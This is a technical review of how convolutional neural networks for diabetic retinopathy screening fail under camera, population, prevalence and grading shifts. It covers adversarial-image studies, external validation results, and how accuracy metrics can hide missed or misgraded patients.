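# Catastrophic failure of convolutional neural networks in diabetic retinopathy detection under distribution shift

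## Screening for diabetic retinopathy and the meaning of catastrophic failure

Diabetic retinopathy (DR) is damage from diabetes to the small blood vessels of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. It is a leading cause of preventable blindness among working-age adults. *Diabetic Retinopathy and Current Treatment Approaches* estimates that about 103 million adults had DR in 2020, including about 28.5 million whose sight was threatened, and that the total may reach 160 million by 2045. Early DR usually has no symptoms, and treatment works best before vision is affected. Health services therefore photograph the retinas of people with diabetes at regular intervals, and trained graders check the images for DR.

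Graders are scarce and reading retinal photographs is slow. Since 2016 developers have offered convolutional neural networks (CNNs) as an alternative. A CNN learns small image filters from examples and applies them across a whole picture. CNNs can match specialists on photographs similar to their training data, but they can do much worse on photographs from another camera, clinic or population. The drop is sometimes severe enough to be called catastrophic failure. Distribution shift is the general term for a difference between a model's training data and the data it is used on.

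### The disease and its grading

The usual input to a DR classifier is a fundus photograph, a colour picture of the back of the eye. A special camera takes it through the pupil, which is sometimes widened with drops. The picture shows the optic disc (where the nerve leaves the eye), the macula (the centre of sharp vision) and the main vessels. DR leaves small marks, of which the earliest is usually the microaneurysm, a bulge in a capillary wall that looks like a red dot. Weakened vessels then bleed, producing haemorrhages, and leak fats, which settle as yellow deposits called hard exudates. Cotton-wool spots are pale patches where nerve fibres have lost their blood supply. Later, the veins become beaded and abnormal small vessels appear within the retina. In the last stage, the oxygen-starved retina grows fragile new vessels, which can bleed into the eye and pull the retina loose.

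Graders use these signs to assign one of five grades on the International Clinical Diabetic Retinopathy (ICDR) scale, described in Cleland (2023), *Comparing the International Clinical Diabetic Retinopathy (ICDR) severity scale*. Grade 0 means no visible DR, and grade 1 (mild) means microaneurysms only. Grade 2 (moderate) covers haemorrhages, hard exudates or cotton-wool spots that fall short of the severe grade. Grade 3 (severe) requires more than twenty haemorrhages in each quarter of the retina, beaded veins in at least two quarters, or prominent abnormal vessels within the retina in at least one. Grade 4 (proliferative) means new vessels, or bleeding in front of the retina or into the gel that fills the eye.

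Swelling of the macula, or macular oedema, has a separate grade because it can accompany any stage of DR. A flat photograph does not show swelling directly, so graders look for hard exudates near the centre of the macula.

Screening usually reduces the five grades to two categories, referable and non-referable. Referable DR is severe enough to send the patient to a specialist, and most studies set the threshold at grade 2 (moderate DR), though their exact definitions differ. In *Development and Validation of a Deep Learning Algorithm*, Gulshan, Peng and colleagues at Google (2016) counted moderate or worse DR, macular oedema, or both. In *A Systematic Comparison of Bayesian Deep Learning Robustness in Diabetic Retinopathy Tasks*, Filos, Farquhar and colleagues (2019) used moderate or worse DR alone and called it sight-threatening. Under both definitions, the distinction between grades 1 and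 2 matters a great deal, even though the only difference may be one small haemorrhage.

### From pixels to a referral

A CNN takes the photograph as a grid of pixels, each with three numbers for red, green and blue. A filter in the first layer is a small block of weights covering, for example, three pixels by three. The network multiplies the weights by the pixel values beneath them, writes the sum of the products into a new grid, and repeats this at the next position. A filter whose weights match a small dark dot gives a high value wherever such a dot occurs, near the macula or far from it. The next layer applies its own filters to the grids from the first, and later layers continue combining local patterns into a description of the whole retina. The last layer reduces that description to one number *z*, and the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e<sup>−z</sup>), converts it into a score between 0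 and 1.

A training algorithm sets the weights by comparing the network's output for each image with the human grade and changing the weights slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this over the whole collection many times. Gulshan and colleagues used a CNN design called Inception-v3, with 22 million adjustable weights, and averaged the outputs of ten such networks.

Developers turn the score into a decision by picking a threshold, and the system refers every patient whose score reaches it. A lower threshold catches more disease but also sends more healthy people to a specialist. Developers normally choose the threshold on development data, and the system then uses the same threshold in clinics whose cameras may raise or lower every score.

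Image size matters too, because developers usually shrink photographs before training, often to 512 by 512 pixels. *Toward Reliable Diabetic Retinopathy Screening* (Bragança, Caliari and colleagues, 2026) reports that a microaneurysm typically spans fewer than three pixels at that resolution. Microaneurysms are the earliest sign of DR, and at this size a little blur or compression may be enough to erase them.

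The Google system is an image-based classifier, in which a single network goes directly from the photograph to the diagnosis. Gulshan and colleagues thought their network had probably learned to recognise haemorrhages and microaneurysms, but acknowledged that they did not know exactly which features it used. A lesion-based system has separate detectors, which may themselves be CNNs, for individual signs of the disease, and a further stage combines their outputs into a diagnosis. A clinician can look at the haemorrhage detector's output and see whether it marked a haemorrhage or a speck of dust. However, experts must mark lesions in the training images, and a sign without a detector does not contribute to the diagnosis.

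An image-based classifier needs only one grade per picture, which makes large training sets easier to build. But any pattern that correlates with the grade in those sets can affect the classifier's score. Bragança and colleagues list illumination, camera signatures and artefacts at the picture's border among the likely sources of such patterns. Splitting the task into detecting individual lesions reduces this risk but doesn't eliminate it, and both designs fail when blur erases the microaneurysms.

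### Measuring a classifier

The table below shows an invented classifier's predictions for 1,000 invented patients. Each row is a true grade and each column a predicted one.

| True grade | Predicted 0 | Predicted 1 | Predicted 2 | Predicted 3 | Predicted 4 | Patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (none) | 640 | 40 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 700 |
| 1 (mild) | 30 | 50 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| 2 (moderate) | 5 | 15 | 110 | 10 | 0 | 140 |
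| 3 (severe) | 0 | 0 | 10 | 25 | 5 | 40 |
| 4 (proliferative) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 15 | 20 |

Suppose the clinic refers everyone with a predicted grade of 2 or more. The classifier flags 180 of the 200 patients with referable DR, so its sensitivity is 90%. It clears 760 of the 800 others, who include the mild cases, so its specificity is 95%. Its accuracy is 94%, but this is less informative than it looks because a program that cleared every patient would score 80%.

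The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC) summarises a model's performance across all possible thresholds. It is the probability that a random diseased patient scores higher than a random healthy one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. With 200 diseased and 800 healthy patients there are 160,000 such pairs, and an AUC of 0.99 means that 1,600 of them are in the wrong order. Those 1,600 could all come from two diseased patients who score below all 800 healthy ones, even if the model ranks everyone else perfectly.

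AUC also depends only on the order of the scores. If a new camera halved every score, the AUC would not change, but no patient's score would reach a threshold of 0.5, so sensitivity would drop to zero.

Quadratic weighted kappa measures agreement between predicted and true grades, with larger penalties for larger errors:

$$\kappa = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\,O_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\,E_{ij}}, \qquad w_{ij} = (i-j)^2$$

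*O* is the number of patients with true grade *i* and predicted grade *j*. *E* is the number expected if the predictions had the same totals but were unrelated to the true grades. The penalty is 1 for an error of one grade and 16 for an error of four grades. For the table, the observed penalties add up to 235 and the expected ones to 2,040, which gives a kappa of 0.88.

If the model instead assigns five of the twenty proliferative patients grade 0 rather than grade 4, a quarter of the people closest to blindness are told they have no retinopathy. Kappa falls to 0.84 and sensitivity to 87.5%, but neither value looks catastrophic.

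### The 2016 result

Gulshan and colleagues trained their CNNs on 128,175 images, each graded three to seven times by a pool of 54 US ophthalmologists and senior trainees. In testing, the CNNs' averaged predictions reached an AUC of 0.991 on EyePACS-1, from the American screening programme EyePACS, and 0.990 on Messidor-2, from three French hospitals. At the threshold meant for screening, sensitivity was 97.5% on EyePACS-1 and 96.1% on Messidor-2, with specificity of 93.4% and 93.9%. They noted that an earlier automated system had similar sensitivity on Messidor-2 but a specificity of only 59.4%, though it was tested against different reference grades. In the survey *From Retinal Pixels to Patients*, Chopra, Sparrenberg and colleagues (2025) credit Gulshan's paper, from Google, with starting the wave of research that followed.

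The two AUCs of 0.99 are weaker evidence about performance in unfamiliar clinics than they appear. Most of this report's evidence will concern external validation, which means testing a finished model on data from a source not used in its training. EyePACS-1 is not an external test set, because EyePACS also supplied training images. Messidor-2 is external, but its images are unusually clean, with graders rejecting only three of 1,748. In EyePACS-1, graders judged 1,158 of 9,946 images not fully gradable, and the AUC of 0.991 excludes them. When those images were included and counted as cases to refer, the AUC was 0.974.

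Voets and co-workers struggled to reproduce this performance when they tried to rebuild Google's system from public images and public labels. Their model reached an AUC of 0.95 on EyePACS data and 0.85 on Messidor-2, according to Chopra and colleagues. This suggests that the original performance depended heavily on private data and careful grading. It doesn't show that Google's own network failed, because the model was newly trained.

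### The public datasets

Google did not release its training set, and much later work relies on six public collections. The largest came from EyePACS through a 2015 competition on the website Kaggle. A single grader labelled each picture, as Papadopoulos, Topouzis and Delopoulos (2021) point out in *An interpretable multiple-instance approach for the detection of referable diabetic retinopathy*, so its labels are noisy. *Ophthalmology and Artificial Intelligence* says the pictures were taken with two Canon models, while *A computer-aided diagnosis system for detecting various diabetic retinopathy grades* lists a variety of cameras. The second account is more plausible, since the EyePACS images in Google's test set came from Canon, Topcon, Centervue and Optovue devices.

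Messidor-2 photographs come from one camera model and have no official DR grades. The University of Iowa and two separate Google panels each published their own grades, so two papers can test on the same photographs but score against different grades. APTOS 2019, another competition set, contains images of patients in rural India from the Aravind Eye Hospital, according to *Graph-enhanced multimodal fusion of vascular biomarkers and deep features*. It doesn't record age, sex or ethnicity, so no one can check whether errors are concentrated in one group of patients. DeepDRiD, which Liu, Wang and colleagues (2022) describe in *DeepDRiD*, is smaller but includes scores for blur, artefacts and framing. It also includes ultra-widefield images, which show far more of the retina than a standard photograph.

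| Dataset | Country | Images | Camera | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaggle/EyePACS | United States | 88,702 | Several models | Five grades, one grader per image |
| Messidor-2 | France | 1,748 | Topcon TRC NW6, 45° view | Several competing sets |
| APTOS 2019 | India | 3,662 with public grades | Various, unspecified | Five grades from trained graders |
| DDR | China | 13,673 | Equipment of 147 hospitals | Five grades and gradability; lesions marked on 755 images |
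| IDRiD | India | 516 | Kowa VX-10 alpha, 50° view | Five grades, macular oedema and lesions |
| DeepDRiD | China | 2,000 standard, 256 ultra-widefield | Standard and ultra-widefield | Five grades from two ophthalmologists, with a third to settle disputes |

### Four ways the data can shift

When a model trained on one of these collections is applied to another, several things change at once. Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, classify such changes by which link between patient, image and label has changed. They write *Z* for the patient's true anatomy, *X* for the image and *Y* for the label.

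The same retina can look different when photographed with different cameras, a change in P(X|Z) that Castro and colleagues call acquisition shift. Lenses, sensors, flash, field of view and the camera's software all contribute. Patients' retinas also differ in pigmentation and optic disc size, which alters the image's colour and texture without any change in disease. Castro and colleagues class this as population shift, a change in P(Z), but the CNN receives unfamiliar pixel values in both cases.

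A shift in **disease prevalence** changes P(Y), the share of patients with the disease. Google's team deliberately overrepresented abnormal images in training, so 28.1% of the graded training images showed referable DR, against 7.8% in EyePACS-1. If nothing else changes, sensitivity and specificity at a fixed threshold stay the same, but the share of referred patients who have the disease changes. The hypothetical classifier above refers 220 patients, of whom 180 (82%) have referable DR. If only 40 of 1,000 patients had referable DR, it would refer 84, of whom 36 (43%) would have it.

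Sensitivity depends on the mix of severity grades among referable patients, because it is an average over those grades. The invented classifier flags all 60 severe and proliferative patients but only 120 of the 140 moderate ones. In a clinic whose referable cases were all moderate, its sensitivity would fall from 90% to 86%, even if the network and the look of the images stayed the same. The severity mix varies widely between public datasets. About 74% of Kaggle/EyePACS images show no DR and 2% show proliferative disease, while *EfficientNetV2 Based Ensemble Model for Quality Estimation of Diabetic Retinopathy Images* reports about 46% and 6% for the standard DeepDRiD images. If the labels record all five grades, a different mix is only a change in P(Y), and developers can correct for it by reweighting the grades. This doesn't work with a yes-or-no label, because the mix of retinas within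 "referable" has itself changed.

Differences in grading change P(Y|X), because graders in two places give the same image different labels. In Cleland's comparison, a retina with two haemorrhages and a few hard exudates is moderate on the ICDR scale, and so referable in most studies, but falls into the lowest diseased grade of the Scottish protocol. Use of the ICDR scale also varies. *Comparison of Validity and Reliability of Manual Consensus Grading*, a screening study in Oslo, allowed dot haemorrhages in the mild grade, whereas Cleland's table puts them in the moderate grade. A model can therefore lose accuracy even when the images are unchanged. Castro and colleagues see no clear remedy unless someone knows how the labels changed, and warn that laborious regrading may be needed.

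Identifying which of these shifts has occurred matters because the remedies differ. *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (2024) notes that techniques for countering a change of scanner fail when prevalence has changed. Yet most comparisons between datasets mix different kinds of shift. Filos and colleagues trained on Kaggle/EyePACS and tested on APTOS, which changed the country, equipment and patients together, so a lower score on that test cannot be attributed to any one of them. The problem is harder in routine clinical use, where images arrive without reference grades and a fall in accuracy may go unnoticed.

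### What counts as catastrophic

The field has no agreed threshold for "catastrophic failure", either for how many grades an error must span or for how far sensitivity must fall. The phrase appears in the title of a 2017 abstract on deliberately altered images, but it can refer to three different events.

One meaning of catastrophic failure is a gross error on a clear case, such as grading proliferative disease as healthy. Bragança and colleagues stress that confusing neighbouring grades may change little for the patient, while missing proliferative DR can delay treatment until the damage is permanent. Clear cases are hard to define, however, because experts often disagree about diseased eyes. All eight ophthalmologists agreed on 85.6% of the non-referable images in EyePACS-1, but on only 19.6% of the referable ones. Requiring unanimity before calling a miss gross will therefore exclude most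 referable cases, while requiring only a bare majority will count some reasonable disagreements between experts as catastrophic failures.

Catastrophic failure can also mean collapse on a whole group of images, such as all those from one camera. Suppose 20 of the 200 diseased patients in the example came from a clinic with a new device, and the classifier flagged 4 of those 20 and 171 of the other 180. Overall sensitivity would be 87.5%, the same as when five proliferative patients went home with a clean result, but the fault and the remedy would be entirely different. How far performance must fall to count as catastrophic is a matter of judgement. The rebuilt Google system had a sensitivity of 81% and a specificity of 68% on Messidor-2, which some would call a collapse and others a poor result.

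The remaining meaning of catastrophic failure is a confident diagnosis of an invalid image, such as a black frame, an eyelid, or a photograph too blurred to read. The sigmoid turns any input into a score between 0 and 1, and nothing marks that score as meaningless unless the developers add a quality check or an uncertainty estimate. The Kaggle/EyePACS set contains many black images, according to *A computer-aided diagnosis system for detecting various diabetic retinopathy grades*. Invalid images have no correct grade, and studies that remove ungradable images before testing do not count these errors in their sensitivity or specificity. In a clinic, a patient can be sent home because a black frame received a low score, even though nobody has examined the retina.

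## Experiments with deliberately altered images

*Catastrophic Failure in Image-Based Convolutional Neural Network Algorithms for Detecting Diabetic Retinopathy* (Lynch, Shah and colleagues, 2017) is a conference abstract from the University of Iowa, whose public record of it contains no abstract text or results. The nearest thing to a result comes from an interview that Michael Abràmoff, a co-author, gave for a magazine article by the American Academy of Ophthalmology. His team changed a small number of pixels in photographs of eyes with diabetic retinopathy. Clinicians still recognised the disease, but image-based CNNs classified the altered photographs as disease-free more than half the time. He said that several different CNNs all made the same mistake. The article does not give the number of photographs or the CNNs' error rate before the change, so "more than half" is only a rough indication.

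Researchers make an adversarial image by slightly changing a retinal photograph, using a network as a guide, so that a classifier gets it wrong while a person still sees the same retina. This kind of distribution shift is artificial, but it makes the cause of an error easier to identify than a comparison between hospitals does. The patient, the disease and the correct grade all stay the same, so any new error must come from the change to the pixels.

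A year later, Shah, Lynch and colleagues (2018) reported a fuller study in *Susceptibility to misdiagnosis of adversarial images*. They altered photographs that showed referable DR and found image-based CNNs significantly more susceptible to the changes than a lesion-based system. According to a review, *Deceptive Tricks in Artificial Intelligence* (Zbrzezny and Grzybowski, 2023), the team took photographs from EyePACS and tuned the changes to one image-based CNN, modelled on an early design, AlexNet. They then gave the altered photographs to a second image-based CNN, modelled on ENet, and to the lesion-based system. Accuracy fell by 45% for the image-based CNN and by 0.6% for the lesion-based system. Because all the photographs showed referable DR, every new error was a missed case.

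### How tiny changes add up

A photograph of 512 by 512 pixels gives a network 786,432 inputs, one for each colour of each pixel. Suppose that each input lies between 0 and 1, and that a very simple classifier multiplies each one by a weight and adds up the products to get its score *z*. The weights have a mean absolute size of 0.001, so no single input matters much. Now suppose every input changes by 0.004, about one step on the 256-level scale of an ordinary image file, and always in the direction that lowers the score. The total shift is

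$$786{,}432 \times 0.001 \times 0.004 \approx 3.1$$

A probability of 0.90 corresponds to a score of about 2.2. Subtracting 3.1 leaves −0.9, which the sigmoid converts to a probability of 0.28. The classification changes from probably diseased to probably healthy, even though the change to each pixel is too small to see.

The result depends on all the changes shifting the output in the same direction. If each input instead moved up or down by 0.004 at random, nearly all the effects would cancel. With weights of equal size, the typical shift would be about 0.0035, almost 900 times smaller. Getting the original shift by changing only a tenth of the inputs would require changes of about 0.04 each, unless those inputs had unusually large weights.

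For very small changes to a given photograph, a CNN's score usually behaves much like a weighted sum of the pixel values, although the CNN itself is more complicated and the weights differ from photograph to photograph. Small changes to many pixels could therefore add up to a large change in the score, as they can in a weighted sum, and experiments can test whether they do.

### Tests on fundus photographs

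In *Adversarial Attack Vulnerability of Medical Image Analysis Systems* (2020), Bortsova, González-Gonzalo and colleagues trained two CNN designs, Inception-v3 and DenseNet-121, to detect referable DR in the Kaggle/EyePACS photographs. They altered images slightly to mislead one network, then tested them on another network trained on the same photographs. No alteration exceeded 1% of the brightness range. The tested networks' AUC fell from 0.86 to 0.44 with one method of generating the alterations and to 0.56 with another.

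Bortsova and colleagues then shuffled the same changes randomly across each photograph, which kept their sizes but destroyed their pattern. The AUC was 0.85, almost the same as for unaltered photographs. So the damage came almost entirely from the pattern rather than the amount of noise, as the linear example predicts. At three times the strength, shuffled changes from one of the methods did lower the AUC to 0.73, so ordinary noise is also harmful when there is enough of it. One weakness is that the researchers, rather than ophthalmologists, judged whether the changes were visible, and they did so on a subset of the photographs.

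They also repeated the test with networks pre-trained on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs. Many developers start with such networks because pre-training improves accuracy. The table shows how much the outcome depended on the network used for tuning.

| Network used to tune the changes | AUC of pre-trained networks | AUC of networks trained from scratch |
|---|---|---|
| None (unaltered photographs) | 0.94 | 0.86 |
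| Pre-trained, same design | 0.00 | 0.63 |
| Pre-trained, different design | 0.24 | 0.71 |
| Trained from scratch, same design | 0.80 | 0.44 |
| Trained from scratch, different design | 0.86 | 0.55 |

An AUC of 0.00 means practically every diseased photograph scored below every healthy one. This result is far worse than guessing, and it can happen because the changes lowered the scores of diseased photographs and raised those of healthy ones. The pre-trained networks performed better than the others on unaltered photographs but worse on photographs altered to mislead another pre-trained network. Bortsova and colleagues had suspected this would happen, reasoning that networks with the same starting point stay partly similar after training and so share weaknesses. Sharing training data had a similar effect. Changes transferred less well between two networks of the same design when each was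 trained on a different random half of the development photographs.

Changes tuned to the network under test can reduce its accuracy to zero. In *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Medical Image Analysis Systems*, Ma, Niu and colleagues (2019) used a pre-trained ResNet-50, another CNN, to detect referable DR in photographs from the same Kaggle collection. Its accuracy was 91% on unaltered photographs. With changes of at most 1/255 per input, accuracy fell to 1.15% under the simplest method they tried and to zero under two stronger ones. According to Ma and colleagues, comparable success on everyday photographs often takes changes of more than 8/255. They attribute the difference mainly to the use of networks much larger than the medical task needs, which makes the error increase sharply with small changes to an image. The fine texture of some medical images may also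 contribute.

Uneven exposure is much more realistic than these changes, none of which looks like anything a camera does. Light enters and leaves the eye through the pupil and reflects off the curved inner surface, so parts of a fundus photograph are often too bright or too dark. In *Adversarial Exposure Attack on Diabetic Retinopathy Imagery*, Cheng, Juefei-Xu and colleagues (2020) altered the exposure in EyePACS photographs and tested three CNNs that assign all five grades: ResNet50, MobileNet and EfficientNet. In one example, ResNet50 correctly graded a healthy retina as having no DR, then graded it as moderate DR after the exposure changed.

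In the subtler version of their test, Cheng and colleagues varied brightness smoothly across the retina. Changes tuned to the network under test caused an error 98.1% to 99.7% of the time, but the same photographs caused errors in the other two networks only 7.8% to 10.9% of the time. Without the smoothing, exposure varied from pixel to pixel like noise, and the success rate on other networks rose to between 45% and 81%. Changes that resembled real lighting therefore had to be fitted more closely to one particular network. This is mildly reassuring about everyday use, though smoothing also limits how strong the change can be.

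A second version, which also mixed neighbouring pixels, transferred better to other networks, with success rates of 24.9% to 84.6%. It was also easier to see and tended to overexpose the picture. Cheng and colleagues take this as evidence that DR grading is sensitive to exposure and low contrast. They may be right, but the experiment lacks the control that makes Bortsova's convincing. It did not test untuned exposure changes of the same strength, so it is impossible to tell how much of the failure came from the tuning and how much from poor exposure. The success rate is also a coarse measure for a five-grade classifier, because grading a moderate case as mild counts the same as grading a proliferative eye as healthy.

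### Are lesion-based systems more robust?

Shah's figures of 45% and 0.6% appear to decisively favour lesion-based systems. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018), which reports on a clinical trial of the lesion-based system IDx-DR, suggests a reason. IDx-DR's detectors for microaneurysms, haemorrhages and exudates are partly redundant, since an eye with referable DR often has more than one kind of lesion. A change that hides the haemorrhages from one detector may leave the exudates visible to another.

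This is plausible, and the system's design also lends it some support. Each detector examines only a region of the retina, so it has fewer inputs over which tiny changes can add up, although its individual weights may be larger. The microaneurysm detector, unlike the others, is not a CNN, so a change tuned to a CNN may not affect it.

Redundancy has limits, however, because most of the detectors are still CNNs and could have the same weakness on a smaller scale. A change that affects the whole picture, such as overexposure, can fade every kind of lesion at once and make several detectors fail together. Redundancy also helps least near the referral threshold, where a single small haemorrhage may separate moderate DR from mild, because there are far fewer lesions to detect than in proliferative disease. The argument for redundancy is therefore stronger for gross misses than for borderline ones,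 and an overall accuracy figure does not separate the two.

The main problem with Shah's comparison is that it tested the image-based design harder than the lesion-based one. The team tuned the changes to one image-based CNN, then tried them on a second image-based CNN and on the lesion-based system, which had much less in common with the first CNN. Later studies show how much the choice of network for tuning can matter. In Bortsova's experiment, the same kind of pre-trained network had an AUC of 0.00 or 0.80 depending on which network the researchers used for tuning. In Cheng's test of smooth exposure changes, photographs tuned to ResNet50 succeeded against it 98.6% of the time, while those tuned to MobileNet succeeded 7.8% of the time, so ResNet50 would have looked robust if Cheng had used only the MobileNet photographs.

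So a fall of 0.6% could mean that the lesion-based system is robust, or that the changes were poorly suited to it. To find out which, researchers would need to tune one set of changes to the complete lesion-based system and another to the image-based CNN, with the same limit on their size. Shah's design, as Zbrzezny and Grzybowski describe it, does not include this step. It does support the narrower conclusion that a weakness common to two image-based CNNs barely affected the lesion-based system, which is useful to know, especially if many clinics buy similar image-based products.

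Shah's study also warrants caution because of its ties to IDx, the company that sells IDx-DR. Three of the study's nine authors worked for IDx, and the last author, Abràmoff, led the group that developed the system. IDx also funded the trial whose report cites the study as evidence of robustness. These ties don't make the result wrong, but a replication by a team with no stake in either design would be stronger evidence.

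### How close these failures are to ordinary practice

In these experiments, a program searches for a small change to each photograph that makes the classifier err. The success rate is the share of photographs for which it finds one, so even a rate of 100% does not measure how often the classifier would be wrong in a clinic. Such changes can exist for every photograph and still be so rare among all possible small changes that no camera ever produces one by chance. In the linear example, random changes of 0.004 would need more than 600 times their typical effect to lower a probability from 0.90 to below 0.50.

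Although the altered photographs look normal, simple detectors can identify them. Ma and colleagues trained such detectors on the internal activations of their ResNet-50, and these separated altered fundus photographs from unaltered ones with an AUC above 0.98. The changes were spread over wide areas outside the lesions, and the regions that most influenced the diagnosis shifted to parts of the picture unrelated to the disease. Ma and colleagues therefore advise caution about using such pictures to evaluate medical classifiers.

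In most of these experiments, researchers also tune a separate change for each photograph, whereas a camera tends to alter all its photographs in a similar way. Zbrzezny and Grzybowski describe a closer analogue studied by Hirano and co-workers, a single faint pattern that can cause errors when added to many images. That pattern was still found through a deliberate search, so it is weak evidence about whether a lens or sensor would ever produce something similar.

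An ordinary camera could also cause such errors without being tuned to do so. A new camera can change the inputs by far more than 0.004, and changes that large can lower the score substantially even if many of them raise it. Suppose a camera shifts every input of the linear classifier by 0.1, and the weights are all the same size. If 52% of the shifts lower the score and 48% raise it, the score falls by the same 3.1, which is enough to turn a confident diagnosis of disease into a clean result. Whether real cameras produce such an imbalance, and for how many patients, depends on the photographs that clinics take.

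## Tests on images from other hospitals and countries

External validation tests a network on real photographs of patients from other hospitals or countries. These tests are better evidence about clinical use than tests on images altered to cause errors, although several kinds of shift usually occur at once.

### Four collapses

The most extreme result comes from QICAF-Net, which classifies fundus photographs as cataract, DR, glaucoma or normal. Abinash and Krishnamoorthy (2026) describe it in *A quantum-inspired cross-attention fusion network for multi-class eye disease classification*. It is a hybrid of a CNN, EfficientNet, and a transformer, a network that divides an image into patches and learns how to combine information from all of them. On test images from its own collection, QICAF-Net detected all 165 cases of DR with no false positives. When first evaluated on 457 photographs of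 moderate or worse DR from Messidor-2, mixed with 3,450 images of the other three classes from a Chinese collection, ODIR-5K, it detected none of the DR cases.

The highest DR probability QICAF-Net gave any of those 457 photographs was 0.17. The model predicts whichever of four classes has the highest probability, which is always at least 0.25 because the four probabilities add up to 1. It therefore could not have classified any of the photographs as DR.

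Abinash and Krishnamoorthy blame a colour cast and a training set dominated by advanced disease. Correcting the colours and averaging the predictions over six versions of each photograph raised sensitivity to 39.6%, with a specificity of 99.9%. The colour cast was probably the smaller problem, because with averaging, the overall score was almost the same without colour correction (0.715) as with it (0.719). DR contributes about 0.14 to that score, so sensitivity for DR must have been well above zero before the correction. It is odd that averaging alone could detect so many more cases, and one possible explanation is a fault in how the first evaluation prepared the images.

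A pure CNN failed in the same direction. Boumeshed, Cherfa and colleagues (2026), in *A Modular Diabetic Retinopathy Analysis Framework for Lesion Segmentation and Severity Grading*, trained an EfficientNet-B0 on 2,930 APTOS images from India and tested it on 1,744 Messidor-2 images from France. Sensitivity for referable DR fell from 92.7% on APTOS to 35.0% on Messidor-2, so the network missed 297 of 457 cases. Specificity rose slightly, from 93.9% to 96.6%. The network graded 86% of the Messidor-2 images as free of DR, although only 58% were. It graded about 19 of the 35 proliferative eyes correctly and the rest too low. Sensitivity on Messidor-2 was even lower in all three repeat training runs.

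Classifiers can also fail in the opposite direction, by labelling nearly every image as diseased, as Nouyed, Al-Mamun and colleagues (2026) found in *Comparative Analysis of General-Purpose vs. Domain-Specific Multimodal Models for Diabetic Retinopathy Classification*. They took RETFound, a transformer pre-trained on about 1.6 million unlabelled retinal images, and fine-tuned its last layers on the 516 images of IDRiD to separate any DR from none. On 1,600 DeepDRiD images from China, its sensitivity was 98.4% and its specificity 0.8%. It correctly identified only about six of some 710 healthy images. The model would miss very few diseased patients, but it would refer almost everyone, which defeats the purpose of screening.

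Nouyed and colleagues also left RETFound's weights unchanged and trained only a linear classifier on its output. This version had a sensitivity of 42.4% and a specificity of 93.0% on the same DeepDRiD images. So the same pre-trained network, adapted with the same 516 photographs, either flagged nearly everyone or missed most of the disease, depending on the method of adaptation. It is evidently hard to predict from the datasets alone which of these failures will occur.

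Training on a narrow group of patients produced the largest drop in AUC. In *Data Homogeneity Effect in Deep Learning-Based Prediction of Type 1 Diabetic Retinopathy*, Lo, Kang and colleagues (2021) trained four CNN designs on photographs of young people with type 1 diabetes at one Taiwanese hospital. On other patients from the same group, the networks detected DR of any grade with a mean AUC of 0.88, and the best reached 0.91. On Kaggle/EyePACS images, the mean was 0.57 and the lowest was 0.54, which is barely better than guessing.

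### Ranking and threshold can fail separately

A classifier can rank patients from other hospitals badly, or it can rank them well but score them on a different scale from the one used to set the threshold. The table shows both failures with six invented patients and a threshold of 0.5.

| Situation | Scores of diseased patients | Scores of healthy patients | AUC | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
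| Home clinic | 0.90, 0.80, 0.60 | 0.40, 0.20, 0.10 | 1.00 | 100% | 100% |
| Every score shrinks to 30% | 0.27, 0.24, 0.18 | 0.12, 0.06, 0.03 | 1.00 | 0% | 100% |
| Same scores, different patients | 0.90, 0.40, 0.10 | 0.80, 0.60, 0.20 | 0.44 | 33% | 33% |

After the scores shrink, a new threshold of 0.15 would fully restore the classifier's performance, but no threshold can separate the two groups when scores are assigned to the wrong patients.

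Boumeshed's CNN ranked images less accurately on Messidor-2 than on APTOS, and its scores were also lower. Its AUC for referable DR fell from 0.984 to 0.795, and the threshold that best balanced sensitivity and specificity fell from 0.187 to 0.007. Boumeshed and colleagues then chose a new threshold using four-fifths of the Messidor-2 images and tested it on the remaining fifth, repeating this until every image had been tested. Sensitivity rose to 67.6%, which reduced missed cases from 297 to about 148, but specificity fell to 77.7%, which increased false referrals from 44 to about 287. This is an improvement, but it requires graded images from the new clinic, and few screening programmes would accept the resulting classifier.

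Fine-tuned RETFound had an AUC of only 0.595 on DeepDRiD, so moving its threshold would mostly have traded false alarms for missed cases. The version with the linear classifier had an AUC of 0.799, and a misplaced threshold probably hurt it more. EyeCLIP, another transformer that Nouyed and colleagues tested with a linear classifier, detected only 21.1% of diseased images, although its AUC was 0.771.

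QICAF-Net's AUC for DR is hard to trust. It was 0.988 while sensitivity was 39.6%, which makes the network look like the clearest case of threshold failure. But every outside image with DR came from Messidor-2 and every one without it came from ODIR-5K, so a network could score well partly by distinguishing the two collections. The training set also included a source listed as "Ocular Recognition", which may be ODIR itself. If so, only the DR photographs came from a new source, and the classifier missed most of them.

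### Smaller losses and systems that held up

In many external tests, performance falls moderately rather than collapsing. Matta, Lamard and colleagues (2023), in *Towards population-independent, multi-disease detection in fundus photographs*, trained an EfficientNet-B5 CNN to detect several eye conditions, using images from OPHDIAT, a screening network for people with diabetes in the Paris region. Its AUC, averaged over those conditions, was 0.957 on other OPHDIAT patients. The average fell even within France, to 0.897 on OphtaMaine, a screening network open to the general population. It was 0.874 on an Indian collection and 0.865 on the Chinese ODIR images.

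These averages cover other conditions as well as DR, and the conditions differ between collections. Matta and colleagues left out hypertension, one of the hardest categories, for OphtaMaine and the Indian collection because too few images showed it. The losses on those two collections may therefore be larger than they look. Adding the other collections to the training data improved the results, though the model still did worse on a collection left out of training.

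*Reproduction study using public data* (Voets, Møllersen and Bongo, 2019), an attempt to rebuild Google's system, is another intermediate case. The AUC of its CNNs was about 0.10 lower on Messidor-2 than on Kaggle/EyePACS, the source of the training images. At the threshold chosen for high sensitivity, sensitivity fell from 90.6% on Kaggle/EyePACS to 81.8% on Messidor-2, and specificity fell from 84.7% to 71.2%. At the threshold chosen for high specificity, the CNNs detected only 68.7% of referable cases on Messidor-2.

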